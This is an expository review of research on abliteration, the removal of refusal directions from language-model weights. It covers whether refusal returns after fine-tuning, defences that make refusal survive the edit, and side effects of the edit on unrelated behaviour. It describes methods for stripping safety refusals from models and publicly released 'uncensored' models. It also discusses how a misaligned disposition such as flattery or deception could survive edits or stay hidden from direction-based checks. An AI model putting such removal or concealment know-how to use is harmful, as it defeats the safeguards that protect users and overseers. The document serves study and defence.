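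A model that nobody has edited can also recognise harm without refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, which refuses harmful requests less reliably in Indian languages than in English. The model's harmfulness direction was nearly the same in all six languages tested, with a cosine of about 0.9 between English and the others, so the model was registering the harm. The change in its activations when it refused was almost perpendicular to that direction. Adding the harmfulness direction at every step of the answer still restored refusal in 65 per cent of the cases where the model had complied with a harmful request, and caused it to refuse only 4 per cent of benign requests. A random direction of the same size restored refusal in about 13 per cent of cases. Recognising harm could therefore cause refusal, but the link between them was weak.

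In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B nearly coincide about a third of the way through the network but are almost perpendicular in the late layers. They saw a similar pattern in four other model families. An edit based on a direction from the middle layers might therefore remove some recognition of harm along with refusal.

A low cosine can also mislead. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) withdrew its own claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, because mistaken refusals of alarming but harmless prompts had lowered the cosine. The steering experiments are firmer evidence for the distinction because they do not rely on cosines. They support the view that refusal normally depends on recognising harm, and that this link can be cut without destroying the recognition.

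### Removing the expression or the cause

Suppose a model flatters its users. One direction might represent what a user hopes to hear, and another might turn the answer into praise. Deleting the direction for praise would stop the compliments, but the model would still represent what the user hopes to hear and could act on it in other ways, such as leaving out bad news. Deleting that representation would remove the basis for both behaviors, but the model probably needs it to be tactful, or even to understand what people are asking for.

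People who remove refusal do not face this choice, because they want the model to stop declining and it doesn't matter to them if it still recognises harmful requests. For a developer trying to remove a misaligned disposition, whatever remains could be the main danger. If the model stopped giving the kind of deceptive answers seen in the tests but kept whatever led it to deceive, it might deceive in ways that nobody had tested.

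The usual method may also favour the direction that expresses a disposition over the one that causes it. A developer would probably take the difference in mean activations between cases where the model misbehaved and cases where it behaved well. Zhao and colleagues found that just before the answer, activations group by what the model is about to do, so a comparison there would tend to find the direction for the behaviour. They could find the harmfulness direction because people can judge whether a request is harmful without seeing the model's reply. For deceit, the equivalent would be cases in which the model had a motive to deceive but did not, and nobody can label a motive by reading the prompt.

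## What further fine-tuning does to an edited model

The results so far come from models that had no further training after the edit. To test whether an edit survives such training, Glass and colleagues edited five chat models, gave them ordinary further training, and then measured their behaviour and the edited weights.

The researchers made two edited versions each of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, SOLAR 10.7B and Qwen3 14B. In one, they suppressed refusal. They used the full projection from the 2024 experiment for the Llama models. For SOLAR and Qwen3, they subtracted only part of what some layers wrote along the direction, choosing the amounts to disturb harmless answers as little as possible. In the other, they shortened the model's answers. They found a direction for brevity by comparing prompts with and without an instruction to be brief, and strengthened it by using a plus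 sign in the projection formula and choosing a strength for each layer. This scales up whatever a layer already writes along the direction, so it can strengthen a tendency but not create one.

They then trained two copies of every edited model, for 20 runs in total. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general question-and-answer dataset, and the other with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the form of preference optimisation in which a separate reward model scores the answers. Training could change every weight, which the researchers considered the harshest test of the edit.

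They wanted training to oppose the edit a little, because otherwise it would hardly test the edit, but they did not choose either dataset to restore refusal. They estimate that about 0.1 per cent of the OpenOrca answers are refusals, or roughly 260 of the examples they used. A similar share of the RLHF prompts were harmful requests. The reward model gave low scores to compliant answers to these requests, so training discouraged compliance without showing the model a written refusal. Few examples in either dataset directly opposed brevity.

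### How much of the behaviour came back

Glass and colleagues counted refusals on 100 harmful requests, using another language model to judge the answers. They defined preservation as

P = (R_original − R_trained) / (R_original − R_edited),

where R is the refusal rate at each stage. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused 98 requests before the edit, 4 after it, and 45 after supervised fine-tuning. That gives P = (98 − 45) / (98 − 4) = 0.56, so the model kept 56 per cent of the edit's effect and lost 44 per cent. The lost share, 1 − P, is the behavioural recovery.

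The table gives refusals per 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then RLHF | Unedited, then supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |

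Behavioural recovery averaged 69 per cent under supervised fine-tuning and 2 per cent under RLHF.

The last column is a control showing how supervised fine-tuning affected unedited models. If it made every model refuse more, the recovery might have little to do with the edit. In four of the five unedited models, fine-tuning changed refusals by at most three requests in 100. SOLAR's refusals rose from 60 to 79, so its apparently complete recovery is partly an effect of the training. The edited SOLAR still refused 17 fewer requests than the unedited one after the same training, and the gaps for the other models ranged from 12 to 51. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the edit's effect in all five models but did not entirely remove it in any.

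SOLAR and Qwen3, the two models with the partial edit, recovered the most. A partial edit leaves the layers some ability to write along the refusal direction, which may make recovery easier. But these models also differ from the Llamas in family and size, so the type of edit may not be the reason.

The RLHF result is less reassuring than it looks because this training was gentler. It ran for about 420 steps instead of 1,024, with a learning rate (which sets the size of each step) one tenth as large. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training method. They also did not measure refusal in unedited models after RLHF, so they can't rule out that this training itself discourages refusal, which would help the edit last. Chance is a less likely explanation, because when they repeated the Qwen3 run five times, the model refused between 13 and 16 requests each time.

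The brevity edit lasted better under supervised fine-tuning. On 300 questions that invite long answers, each with an instruction to answer briefly, the edit cut the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. After RLHF, the edited models averaged 59.4 tokens and unedited models given the same training averaged 95.9, so most of the shortening came from the edit.

After supervised fine-tuning the average was 68.6 tokens, a mean recovery of 27 per cent, but the models differed widely. The Llama models kept the whole effect, and two of them gave even shorter answers than before. SOLAR's answers returned to their original length. Qwen3 regained about 10 of the 14 tokens it had lost, but its answers originally averaged only 31 tokens, so a small change is a large percentage. The brevity test had no unedited control under supervised fine-tuning, so the training itself may have shortened the two Llamas'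 answers.

### What training did to the edit

One explanation for the return of refusal would be that training had simply put back what the edit took out. To check, Glass and colleagues compared the weights at each stage. Their vector recovery ratio uses the row dᵀW, which records how strongly each column of W writes along the edited direction d, and measures how much of the row's length has returned:

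ρ = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖).

A ρ of 0 means that none of the length has returned, and 1 means that all of it has. For refusal under supervised fine-tuning, ρ averaged 0.010 and stayed below 0.02 in all 20 runs.

Two rows can have the same length and quite different entries, so the researchers also measured how much of the edit training had reversed. If E is the change made by the edit and U the change made by training, then

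share reversed = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖².

Here ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖E‖² is the sum of the squares of E's entries. If training exactly undid the edit, U would equal −E and the share would be 100 per cent. The share averaged 0.09 per cent across the 20 runs and was highest, at 0.79 per cent, in the SOLAR model whose refusals had fully returned.

For a full projection, the two measures have a simple relation. The edit sets the row dᵀW to zero, so any row that exists after training must come from U. It follows that

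share reversed = ρ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the new row, dᵀU, and the original one. Take an original row of (3, 4), which has length 5. If training adds (0.03, 0.04), one per cent of the length has returned with its old pattern, and both measures equal 0.01. If training adds (0.04, −0.03), the same length has returned, so ρ is still 0.01. But this row is perpendicular to the original, so training has reversed none of the edit.

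The real models were close to the second case. In the six runs that used a full projection, the cosine averaged 0.071. With a ρ of 0.010, that would mean a reversal of about 0.07 per cent.

However, training changed the weights proportionally more along the edited direction, d, than along random ones. Glass and colleagues measured the size of the update along d as a fraction of what the original weights wrote along it, and did the same for 1,000 random directions. The update averaged 1.21 per cent along d and 0.55 per cent along the random directions. The ratio between the two, calculated for each run and then averaged, was 2.9.

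The form of a gradient descent update suggests why it can be large along d without restoring the old weights. In the simplest case, a training step changes W by a multiple of gzᵀ, where z is the layer's internal vector on the current example and g measures how the training error would change if the residual stream changed. The component of this update along d is proportional to (dᵀg)zᵀ. dᵀg is large if later layers respond strongly to d, as they probably still do, since the edit did not change the weights that read from the stream. But the pattern of the new row comes from z, the layer's activity on the new training text, so it need not resemble the row that earlier safety training had built up.

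The extra change along the direction also occurs when there is no edit to undo. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned unedited models and found that the updates fell on the refusal direction 2.1 to 2.5 times as much as on a random one. The averages for each type of run in the study by Glass and colleagues point the same way:

| Edit and training | Behavioural recovery | ρ | Share of edit reversed | Update along d compared with random |
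|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, supervised fine-tuning | 69% | 0.0102 | 0.27% | 2.52 times |
| Refusal, RLHF | 2% | 0.0053 | 0.04% | 4.06 times |
| Brevity, supervised fine-tuning | 27% | 0.0004 | 0.04% | 1.65 times |
| Brevity, RLHF | −3% | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 3.45 times |

Updates favoured the edited direction most in the refusal runs under RLHF, where almost no refusal came back.

Across the 20 runs, the correlation between behavioural recovery and ρ was 0.23, too weak to distinguish from zero in so small a sample. A modest link is still possible, and supervised fine-tuning of the refusal models produced the highest averages for both. The sizes are better evidence, because an average recovery of 69 per cent is hard to explain as training undoing the edit when the reversal was 0.27 per cent. In these runs the edit persisted in the weights, but its effect on behaviour often did not.

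### How refusal can return around the edit

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose harmful and harmless inputs differ by 2.0 along the refusal direction r̂ and by 0.5 along a perpendicular direction s. A later layer gives r̂ a weight of 1 and s a weight of 0, and turns the result into words of refusal. Before the edit, the layer receives a signal of 2.0. The edit removes the difference along r̂ and leaves only the 0.5 along s, which has no weight in that layer, so the model complies.

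Further training then gives the layer a weight of 4 on s. It now receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, the same signal as before, and the model refuses again. No layer writes along r̂, so ρ and the share reversed are both still zero. Repeating the original edit would have no effect because nothing is left along r̂ to remove.

The weight that changed here is in a matrix that reads from the residual stream. Glass and colleagues measured only the attention and MLP output matrices, which write to the stream, because those were the ones they had edited. They infer that the models bypassed the edit, but they did not trace how. Candidates for s in real models include the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues separated from refusal and the independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

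*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) had reported a similar result in DistilBERT, a much smaller language model. Researchers deleted the neurons that responded most to place names, then retrained the model. The concept reappeared in other neurons, including some in earlier layers. The experiment removed individual neurons instead of a direction, but there too the model recovered the function without regaining the deleted parts.

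*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is a closer comparison. It describes an attempt to make an abliterated Llama 3 8B safe again without examples of refusal. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether its answer is harmful. They trained the model to produce activations that the probes classify as harmless.

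When the probes stayed fixed, training moved the model's activations to the harmless side, but the model kept giving harmful answers. Harmful compliance fell substantially only when the researchers kept updating the probes. Even then, explicit refusals made up at most 1 per cent of the answers. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained model said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

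The researchers then abliterated the retrained model again. On a scale of harmful compliance from 0 to 1, its score changed by no more than 0.07, whereas abliterating an ordinary Llama 3 8B raised the score from 0.09 to 0.76. This shows that an edited model can learn to avoid giving harmful help in a way that doesn't depend on the refusal direction. It doesn't show how refusal returns under routine fine-tuning, because this was deliberate safety training and some of the harmless answers were broken text.

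Glass and colleagues expect that repeating their edit after training would also have little effect, but they did not try it. Their weight measurements do not rule out a larger effect. A new row with one per cent of the original's length could carry more than one per cent of the original signal if it lined up closely with the layer's activity on harmful requests. Some of the recovered refusal might then still depend on r̂, and a second projection would remove that part. If the recovered refusal depends on s, a developer would first have to find s. Measuring activations along r̂ in the retrained models would help to show which direction the refusal depends on.

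### An abliterated model trained to repair its scores

People were fine-tuning abliterated models well before this study. In *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (June 2024), Labonne applied the edit to Daredevil 8B, a merge of Llama 3 8B variants. The edited model scored lower than the original on every benchmark. To repair the damage, Labonne trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using a low-rank adapter.

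According to the model card, *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, the edit lowered the average over one set of benchmarks from 55.87 to 55.06, and further training restored it to 55.87. TruthfulQA fell the most, from 59.05 to 57.47, and ended slightly above its original score, at 59.36. Only the arithmetic test GSM8K did not improve with the training.

This result does not establish that abliteration survives further training. Labonne checked for refusal before the repair, by reading answers to four harmful instructions, but reported only benchmark scores afterward. The model card calls the final model "uncensored" without giving a refusal rate. Neither page states whether the preference pairs included refusals, so it is also unclear whether the training would have tended to restore refusal.

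The label may still be accurate, but the rise on TruthfulQA gives some reason for doubt. Arditi and colleagues suggested that losing refusal lowers scores on this test, so a recovered score might mean that some caution has come back. Preference training could also raise the score for unrelated reasons.

The repaired model was later one of those steered towards refusal in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024). Adding a refusal vector made every steered model refuse harmful requests more often. This suggests that the parts of the repaired model that turn such a signal into a refusal survived both the edit and the training, which is consistent with what the edit leaves in place. But it is weak evidence of how often the model refused without steering. Labonne's case is good evidence that further training can repair lost ability, but it provides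 almost no evidence about whether the edit's effect on refusal lasts.

### How much depends on the new data

Glass and colleagues think that the original behaviour returns to the extent that training works against the edit. Refusal came back after supervised fine-tuning on data that included refusals, while brevity mostly held when little in the data opposed it. But these are different behaviours, and the researchers never varied the number of refusals within one dataset, a gap they acknowledge. SOLAR does not fully fit the explanation either, because it lost all of its brevity on data with few examples that directly encouraged long answers.

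Fine-tuning an unedited model on a small set of harmless examples can weaken refusal if none of the examples contain refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 ordinary instructions and answers, with no harmful requests and no refusals. The share of harmful requests that it answered unsafely rose from 6 to 75 per cent. There is no obvious reason why such training would restore refusal in an abliterated model.

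Glass and colleagues' unedited models went through far more training than Guo and colleagues' model and mostly kept refusing. The one refusal in every thousand answers may have been enough to maintain the behaviour. But Guo and colleagues' training also did more damage to the model, lowering its MMLU score from 69 to 55 per cent. When they used a low-rank adapter instead of changing all the weights, only 2.4 per cent of the answers were unsafe, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the data.

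Guo and colleagues then tried to restore refusal. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of unsafe answers to zero after training on 100 ordinary examples, and fifty were enough after training on 5,000. By that standard, the roughly 260 refusals in Glass and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning data look like plenty. But Guo and colleagues' models had lost refusal through training, and an abliterated model, which has had a direction projected out of its weights, might need more examples.

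Their explanation for the quick recovery could apply to abliterated models too. They found that fine-tuning had left the model's internal recognition of harm largely intact but had disrupted the late computation that turns it into refusal. Copying the final layer's activations from the refusing model into the weakened one restored 97 per cent of its original preference for refusal words over compliance words. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, cut unsafe answers from 60 to 2 per cent in one version of Llama 3.1. If abliteration also leaves the recognition of harm in place, later training only has to reconnect it to refusal, which is much less work than teaching a model from scratch what is harmful.

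The same could happen to a misaligned disposition if an edit removed its expression but left its cause. A few examples of the old behaviour in a large dataset, chosen for other reasons, might bring it back. The developer who made the edit could search their own training data for such examples, but not the data of everyone who downloads the model. Inspecting the weights would not help much either, since the edit was still almost entirely there in all 20 of Glass and colleagues' runs. They recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training. For an open-weight model, whoever did that training would have to run the test, and they may not know that the model was edited.

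## Newer and hardened models that go on refusing after the edit

The thirteen models in the 2024 experiment are now old, and people who abliterate newer models have sometimes found them harder to change. In 2026, the developer of an alternative editing method reported that deleting a direction usually works on older models but tends to fail on the latest generation. If that were a general trend, people couldn't rely on this kind of edit in future models, whatever behaviour they wanted to remove.

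### Five pairs of older and newer models

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Richard Young tested the claim on five pairs of chat models. Each pair consisted of two releases from the same model family, 9 to 23 months apart. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth was a smaller Qwen pair.

For each model and each kind of edit, an automated search tried 100 versions. Young set a limit on how much an edit could change the start of the model's answers to harmless requests, and kept the version with the fewest refusals among those within the limit. Young then ran the selected versions on 972 harmful prompts set aside for testing and used WildGuard, a model that classifies responses, to count the refusals.

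Most of the edits removed one or more refusal directions. Another edit used no direction and instead optimised each weight matrix so that its output on harmful requests resembled its output on harmless ones. The table shows how many percentage points more or less often the newer model refused than the older one.

| Pair | Before any edit | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimised edit |
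|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| Qwen (large) | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Qwen (small) | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |

The newer Mistral and Qwen models already refused more than the older ones before the edits. After subtracting that difference, the direction-based edits worked about as well on the newer Qwen models as on the older ones, and better on the newer Mistral. Only the OLMo pair shows a large increase in refusal after the edits that was not there before them.

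Chance also affects the results, because the search starts from random settings. When Young repeated the searches on the small Qwen pair, the refusal rate of the selected model typically changed by 9 points and in one case by 25, and the 14-point increase after the optimised edit disappeared. Young ran each search on the larger models only once, so the only estimate of their run-to-run variation comes from the small pair. By that estimate, only one change in the last two columns clearly exceeded run-to-run variation, the OLMo increase after direction-based edits (95 per cent interval 22 to 52 points).

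The Gemma result depended on the prompts. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher than the older one's on 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled, but 7 points lower on the other 772 prompts, which came from public benchmarks. One direction-based edit failed on the newer Gemma, which refused 89 per cent of the prompts before the edit and 90 per cent after it. The optimised edit reduced the same model's refusal rate to 0.6 per cent, so testing only the first edit would have made the model seem very resistant.

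Young predicted that the newer model of each pair would keep more refusal after every kind of edit. None of the four larger pairs fit this prediction, so the paper concludes that removal has not become "uniformly harder". Five pairs are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and the two models in a pair differ in size, architecture and training data as well as in age. All the refusal counts come from automatic judges. One of these, WildGuard, has the same developer as the OLMo models, which might have biased the most important result, but a second judge measured the OLMo increase at 32 points instead of 37.

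"Harder" here means harder for a search of 100 trials. Other people had already published abliterated versions of some of the same models, and several refused less than any version the study produced. A public version of the newer OLMo refused 0.7 per cent of the prompts, compared with 10.8 per cent for the study's best version. The OLMo increase is therefore good evidence that a newer model can resist a standard direction-based edit, but not that its refusal is hard to remove by every method.

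### Resistance that nobody designed

A newer model might resist the edit because of its architecture. The proof that orthogonalization keeps a direction out of the residual stream assumes that each matrix's output goes straight into the stream. The Gemma and OLMo models in the study, old and new, first rescale that output and multiply each entry by its own learned number. This multiplication can restore part of the deleted direction. Suppose that r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and an edited layer produces (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. If the learned numbers are 2 and 1, the stream receives (1.6, −0.6), whose component along r̂ is 0.96 − 0.48 = 0.48.

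Young corrected one of the direction-based edits for this leak, and refusal fell in all four models. But the refusal gap between the two OLMo models narrowed only from 61 points to 57, so the leak explains little of that gap. Young did not correct the other direction-based edits.

Later layers can also make up for a deleted component without further training. Young cites 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues, who called this self-repair the hydra effect. A late layer might add little to the refusal signal when an earlier layer has supplied it, and more when the signal is missing. Deleting the earlier layer's contribution would then remove less refusal than expected. After a full projection, the late layer would have to use some direction other than r̂. A model with stronger self-repair would keep more refusal after the same edit, even if its developers had never considered abliteration. Young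 did not measure self-repair in any of the models, so this is only a possible explanation.

Ordinary differences in safety training may also matter. In an experiment that Young also cites, deleting a single direction from a small OLMo 2 model worked less well when the model had learned to open its refusals in more varied ways. Other researchers have deliberately changed refusal training to make this kind of edit less effective.

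### Longer refusals and earlier safety training

Chat models tend to refuse in short, standard phrases. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suggested that this concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help write longer refusals, each of which gave a neutral overview of the topic, declined the request, and then explained why the request was unethical. They reasoned that a longer response with more varied content would need a more spread-out signal.

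They fine-tuned three small models on 4,289 harmful prompts paired with these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. Then they computed a new refusal direction for each model and projected it out of the weights.

| Model | Refusals after the edit, original model | Refusals after the edit, model trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
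| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

The edit also had less effect on the model's internal separation of harmful and harmless prompts. In the 1.5B model, it reduced the distance between the two groups' average activations by 38 per cent without the new training, but by only 13 per cent with it. This is consistent with a more widely spread signal but doesn't prove it.

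The hardened models were compared with the original models, which had no extra safety training, so some of the benefit might come from seeing thousands more refusals, whatever their length. The scoring may also have contributed to the measured benefit, because the judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe. An edited model's answer would probably still have counted as safe if it gave the harmless overview and then stopped without declining.

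Safety training can also begin much earlier, while a model is first learning to predict text. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) used published checkpoints of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The developers of these checkpoints had used different combinations of safety measures: filtering out unsafe text, rewriting some of it as educational or cautionary material, tagging passages as harmful or safe, and including dialogues in which an assistant refuses. Agnihotri and colleagues removed a direction from each checkpoint at run time and compared its answers to 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after.

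The checkpoint that combined all four measures lost the least refusal. The one with only filtering and rewriting had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts before the edit, but it complied with many of them afterwards. So a model's refusal rate before an edit was a poor guide to how much refusal would survive. None of the checkpoints was trained on refusals alone, so the paper did not directly test its conclusion that such training is fragile. The checkpoint that added refusals to filtered and rewritten text retained its refusal fairly well.

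A larger problem is how the researchers found the direction. As they describe it, they centred the harmful and harmless activations each on their own average, then took the axis along which the combined points varied most. This removes the difference between the two averages, which is what the 2024 method uses. Where refusal survived, the edit may therefore have missed the refusal direction. Qwen3, one of their comparison models, lost no refusal, whereas Glass and colleagues removed most of Qwen3 14B's refusals with a direction-based edit. The checkpoints are a promising way to study where resistance comes from, but this result needs repeating with a better direction.

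### Training with the direction removed

A more direct defence is to train the model to refuse even while the edit is applied. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, arrived at this defence by studying jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They found that four quite different kinds of jailbreak moved a model's activations away from the refusal direction. When they restored the component along that direction, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Deleting the direction could therefore stand in for many attacks during training, and it took far less computation than searching for new jailbreak prompts.

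Their method fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. On a share p of the harmful examples, it removes the refusal direction while the model computes its answer. Training minimises the average of

L = −p log P(refusal, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal, direction intact) − log P(helpful answer),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the example answer. The first term is small only if the model refuses without the direction. The last term stops the model from learning to refuse everything. Because the direction shifts as the weights change, the researchers recomputed it every four training steps.

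With r̂ removed, training can still make refusal more likely by making it depend on another direction, as in the earlier example of r̂ and s.

Yu and colleagues also trained each model on the same examples with the direction left in place. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each version answered harmfully when the researchers ablated the direction.

| Model | Original | Trained with direction intact | Trained with direction removed |
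|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

More refusal training helped somewhat in two of the models, but removing the direction during training helped much more in all three. Under ablation, the retrained Llama still began in a chatty, compliant tone, as the ordinary model did, but then declined, so the edit still changed how its answers began but no longer determined whether it refused.

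Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left the method out of their comparisons because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its reported performance. They instead tested a successor method from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025). It removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions, so the model has to rebuild refusal from what is left. It also trains the model to refuse even when its response begins by agreeing to the request.

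In Coalson and Hong's tests, ablating the difference of means made an ordinary Llama 3 8B give harmful answers to 92 per cent of harmful requests. Training the model with random removal reduced this to 16 per cent. But the trained model still gave harmful answers to 37.5 per cent when they ablated a direction found by gradient descent, using Wollschläger and colleagues' method. A model can thus resist ablation with one estimate of the direction and still be fairly vulnerable to ablation with another.

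### Building several directions

Coalson and Hong argue that ordinary refusal is "fail-open" because deleting a single direction usually disables it, much as an electric lock releases when the power goes off. They wanted a "fail-closed" model, whose remaining directions would be enough to keep it refusing.

Their training runs in rounds. In each round, they use gradient descent to find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, and add it to a list. Then they fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests while every direction on the list is missing. On harmless requests they leave the activations alone and train the model to answer as it did originally. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions, the removal step is

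h′ = h − QQᵀh.

When the list has only one direction, this is ordinary directional ablation. By the tenth round, the model has to refuse with all ten directions found so far removed.

For Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the rate of harmful answers from 0 to only 1 per cent. The researchers compared this with a version in which each training round removed only the latest direction, leaving the earlier ones available. That version also learned several directions that could cause refusal, but removing them all together raised harmful answers to 97 per cent. The model therefore kept refusing only if training had forced it to refuse with all the earlier directions removed at once.

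When added to harmless requests, three of the ten directions made the model refuse more than 90 per cent of the time, and two others had a weaker but noticeable effect. The last five were barely active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have pushed refusal into nonlinear forms that a search for directions cannot detect. The model clearly had more than one refusal mechanism, though saying it had ten independent ones would overstate the result.

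The 1 per cent figure also comes from ablating directions that the model had been trained to do without. When the researchers used gradient descent to find a new direction in the finished model and ablated it, 17 per cent of the answers were harmful. That is far below the original model's 93 per cent, but the defence was still incomplete. The figure for the three other models in this test was at most 1.5 per cent. The researchers did not test models trained to reason at length before answering, which may produce refusal differently.

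A high refusal rate after the edit can also make a defence look better than it is. In the same tests on Llama 3 8B, an older form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's input held up slightly better against ablation than the fail-closed model did, although it never removes a refusal direction during training. But the model trained this way complied with only 18 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 92 per cent for the fail-closed model. It may have kept refusing after the edit largely because it refused so readily before it.

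### Hiding the direction

All these defences leave a difference between harmful and harmless activations for an editor to find. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, instead trained models to make that difference hard to measure. They defined the separation along r̂ as

(m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average measurements for harmful and harmless prompts, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. If the averages are 6 and 2 and both variances are 1, the separation is 16 / 2 = 8. Moving the averages to 4.5 and 3.5 lowers it to 0.5, and the two groups overlap heavily. Training reduced the separation while rewarding the model for giving the same refusals and the same helpful answers as before.

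After a standard direction-based edit, ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.80 for harmful compliance on a scale from 0 to 1, while the retrained version scored 0.05. The retrained model still refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, but it no longer distinguished them mainly along the direction that the standard method finds. The researchers did not test an editor who uses optimisation to search for a new direction in the retrained model, and they do not claim that the defence would hold against everyone. Some earlier defences have failed against stronger attempts to remove refusal, and others seemed to hold only because they had made the model evasive or incoherent.

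### What rebuilding could mean for a misaligned disposition

None of these researchers tried to protect or remove a misaligned disposition, so any lesson about one is an inference. But the training methods don't depend on the behaviour being desirable. They remove the direction a model normally uses to produce the behaviour and still reward the behaviour, so the model learns to produce it another way. Continued training that rewards a misaligned tendency might rebuild it in the same way.

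Suppose a developer deletes a direction for flattery, then continues training the model on ratings from users who prefer flattering answers. The edit keeps the direction out of the residual stream, much as Yu and colleagues did during training, and the ratings reward any flattery the model produces without it. If the developer noticed the flattery returning, deleted the new direction and resumed the same training, this would start to resemble Coalson and Hong's rounds. The earlier deletions would probably remain, since Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely reversed their edits. After several rounds, the flattery might be harder to delete than at the start.

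Brugere and colleagues deliberately trained models to hide the refusal direction, and those models still refused even though the usual comparison of averages no longer found a useful direction. If a misaligned disposition took a similar form, a developer who looked for its direction and found nothing might wrongly conclude that the disposition was gone. Brugere and colleagues' results don't show that this would happen without deliberate training.

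As with the return of refusal under ordinary fine-tuning, the risk depends on what the later training rewards. The defences used thousands of examples chosen to make the model refuse, while ordinary training might reward a misaligned tendency only weakly or not at all. A developer who plans to keep training an edited model therefore has good reason to find out what originally rewarded the tendency and correct that before relying on the edit.

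## Side effects on behaviour that has nothing to do with refusal

A lasting edit can still be a bad one if it changes more than its target. Publishers of abliterated models say that the edit stops the model from refusing and otherwise leaves it the same. Most benchmark scores hardly changed in the 2024 experiment, which seemed to support this claim, but the experiment did not test whether the models had become, for example, more optimistic or less cautious.

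### 21,600 bets on Polish shares

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such a change using a task unrelated to harmful requests. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the coming week. Every model worked from the same analysts' briefs and debate transcript, which an automated system had prepared in advance. Fafuła tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, each in its original version and in an abliterated version from the same publisher. Each model made five attempts at predicting each of 60 shares in each of 18 weeks, which gave 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all.

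Whether a share rises or falls over a single week is close to random, and none of the models showed any skill at predicting it. A consistent difference between an original model and its abliterated copy therefore reflects the models' inclinations rather than their forecasting ability. The original models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, so the edit had no refusals to remove, and any difference it made was a side effect.

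Before collecting the data, Fafuła preregistered three predictions, including that the abliterated models would bet on a rise more often. They did, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma (95 per cent interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 in Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). The intervals are fairly wide because Fafuła treated the 18 weeks, not the thousands of decisions, as the independent observations. The Polish market rose during the period, but both versions of each model received the same evidence, and the gap was still 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen in the weeks when the market fell.

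The other two predictions did not get a proper test. Fafuła expected the abliterated models to give fewer answers with a stated confidence of 0.45 or less, but almost no answers from any model had confidence that low. Fafuła also expected the abliterated models to use fewer words of doubt. The plan required a fixed list of such words before the run, but Fafuła drew it up afterwards. The results on confidence and wording are therefore exploratory and need confirming in a new experiment.

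| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Preregistered |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words | −0.95 | −2.17 | Exploratory |
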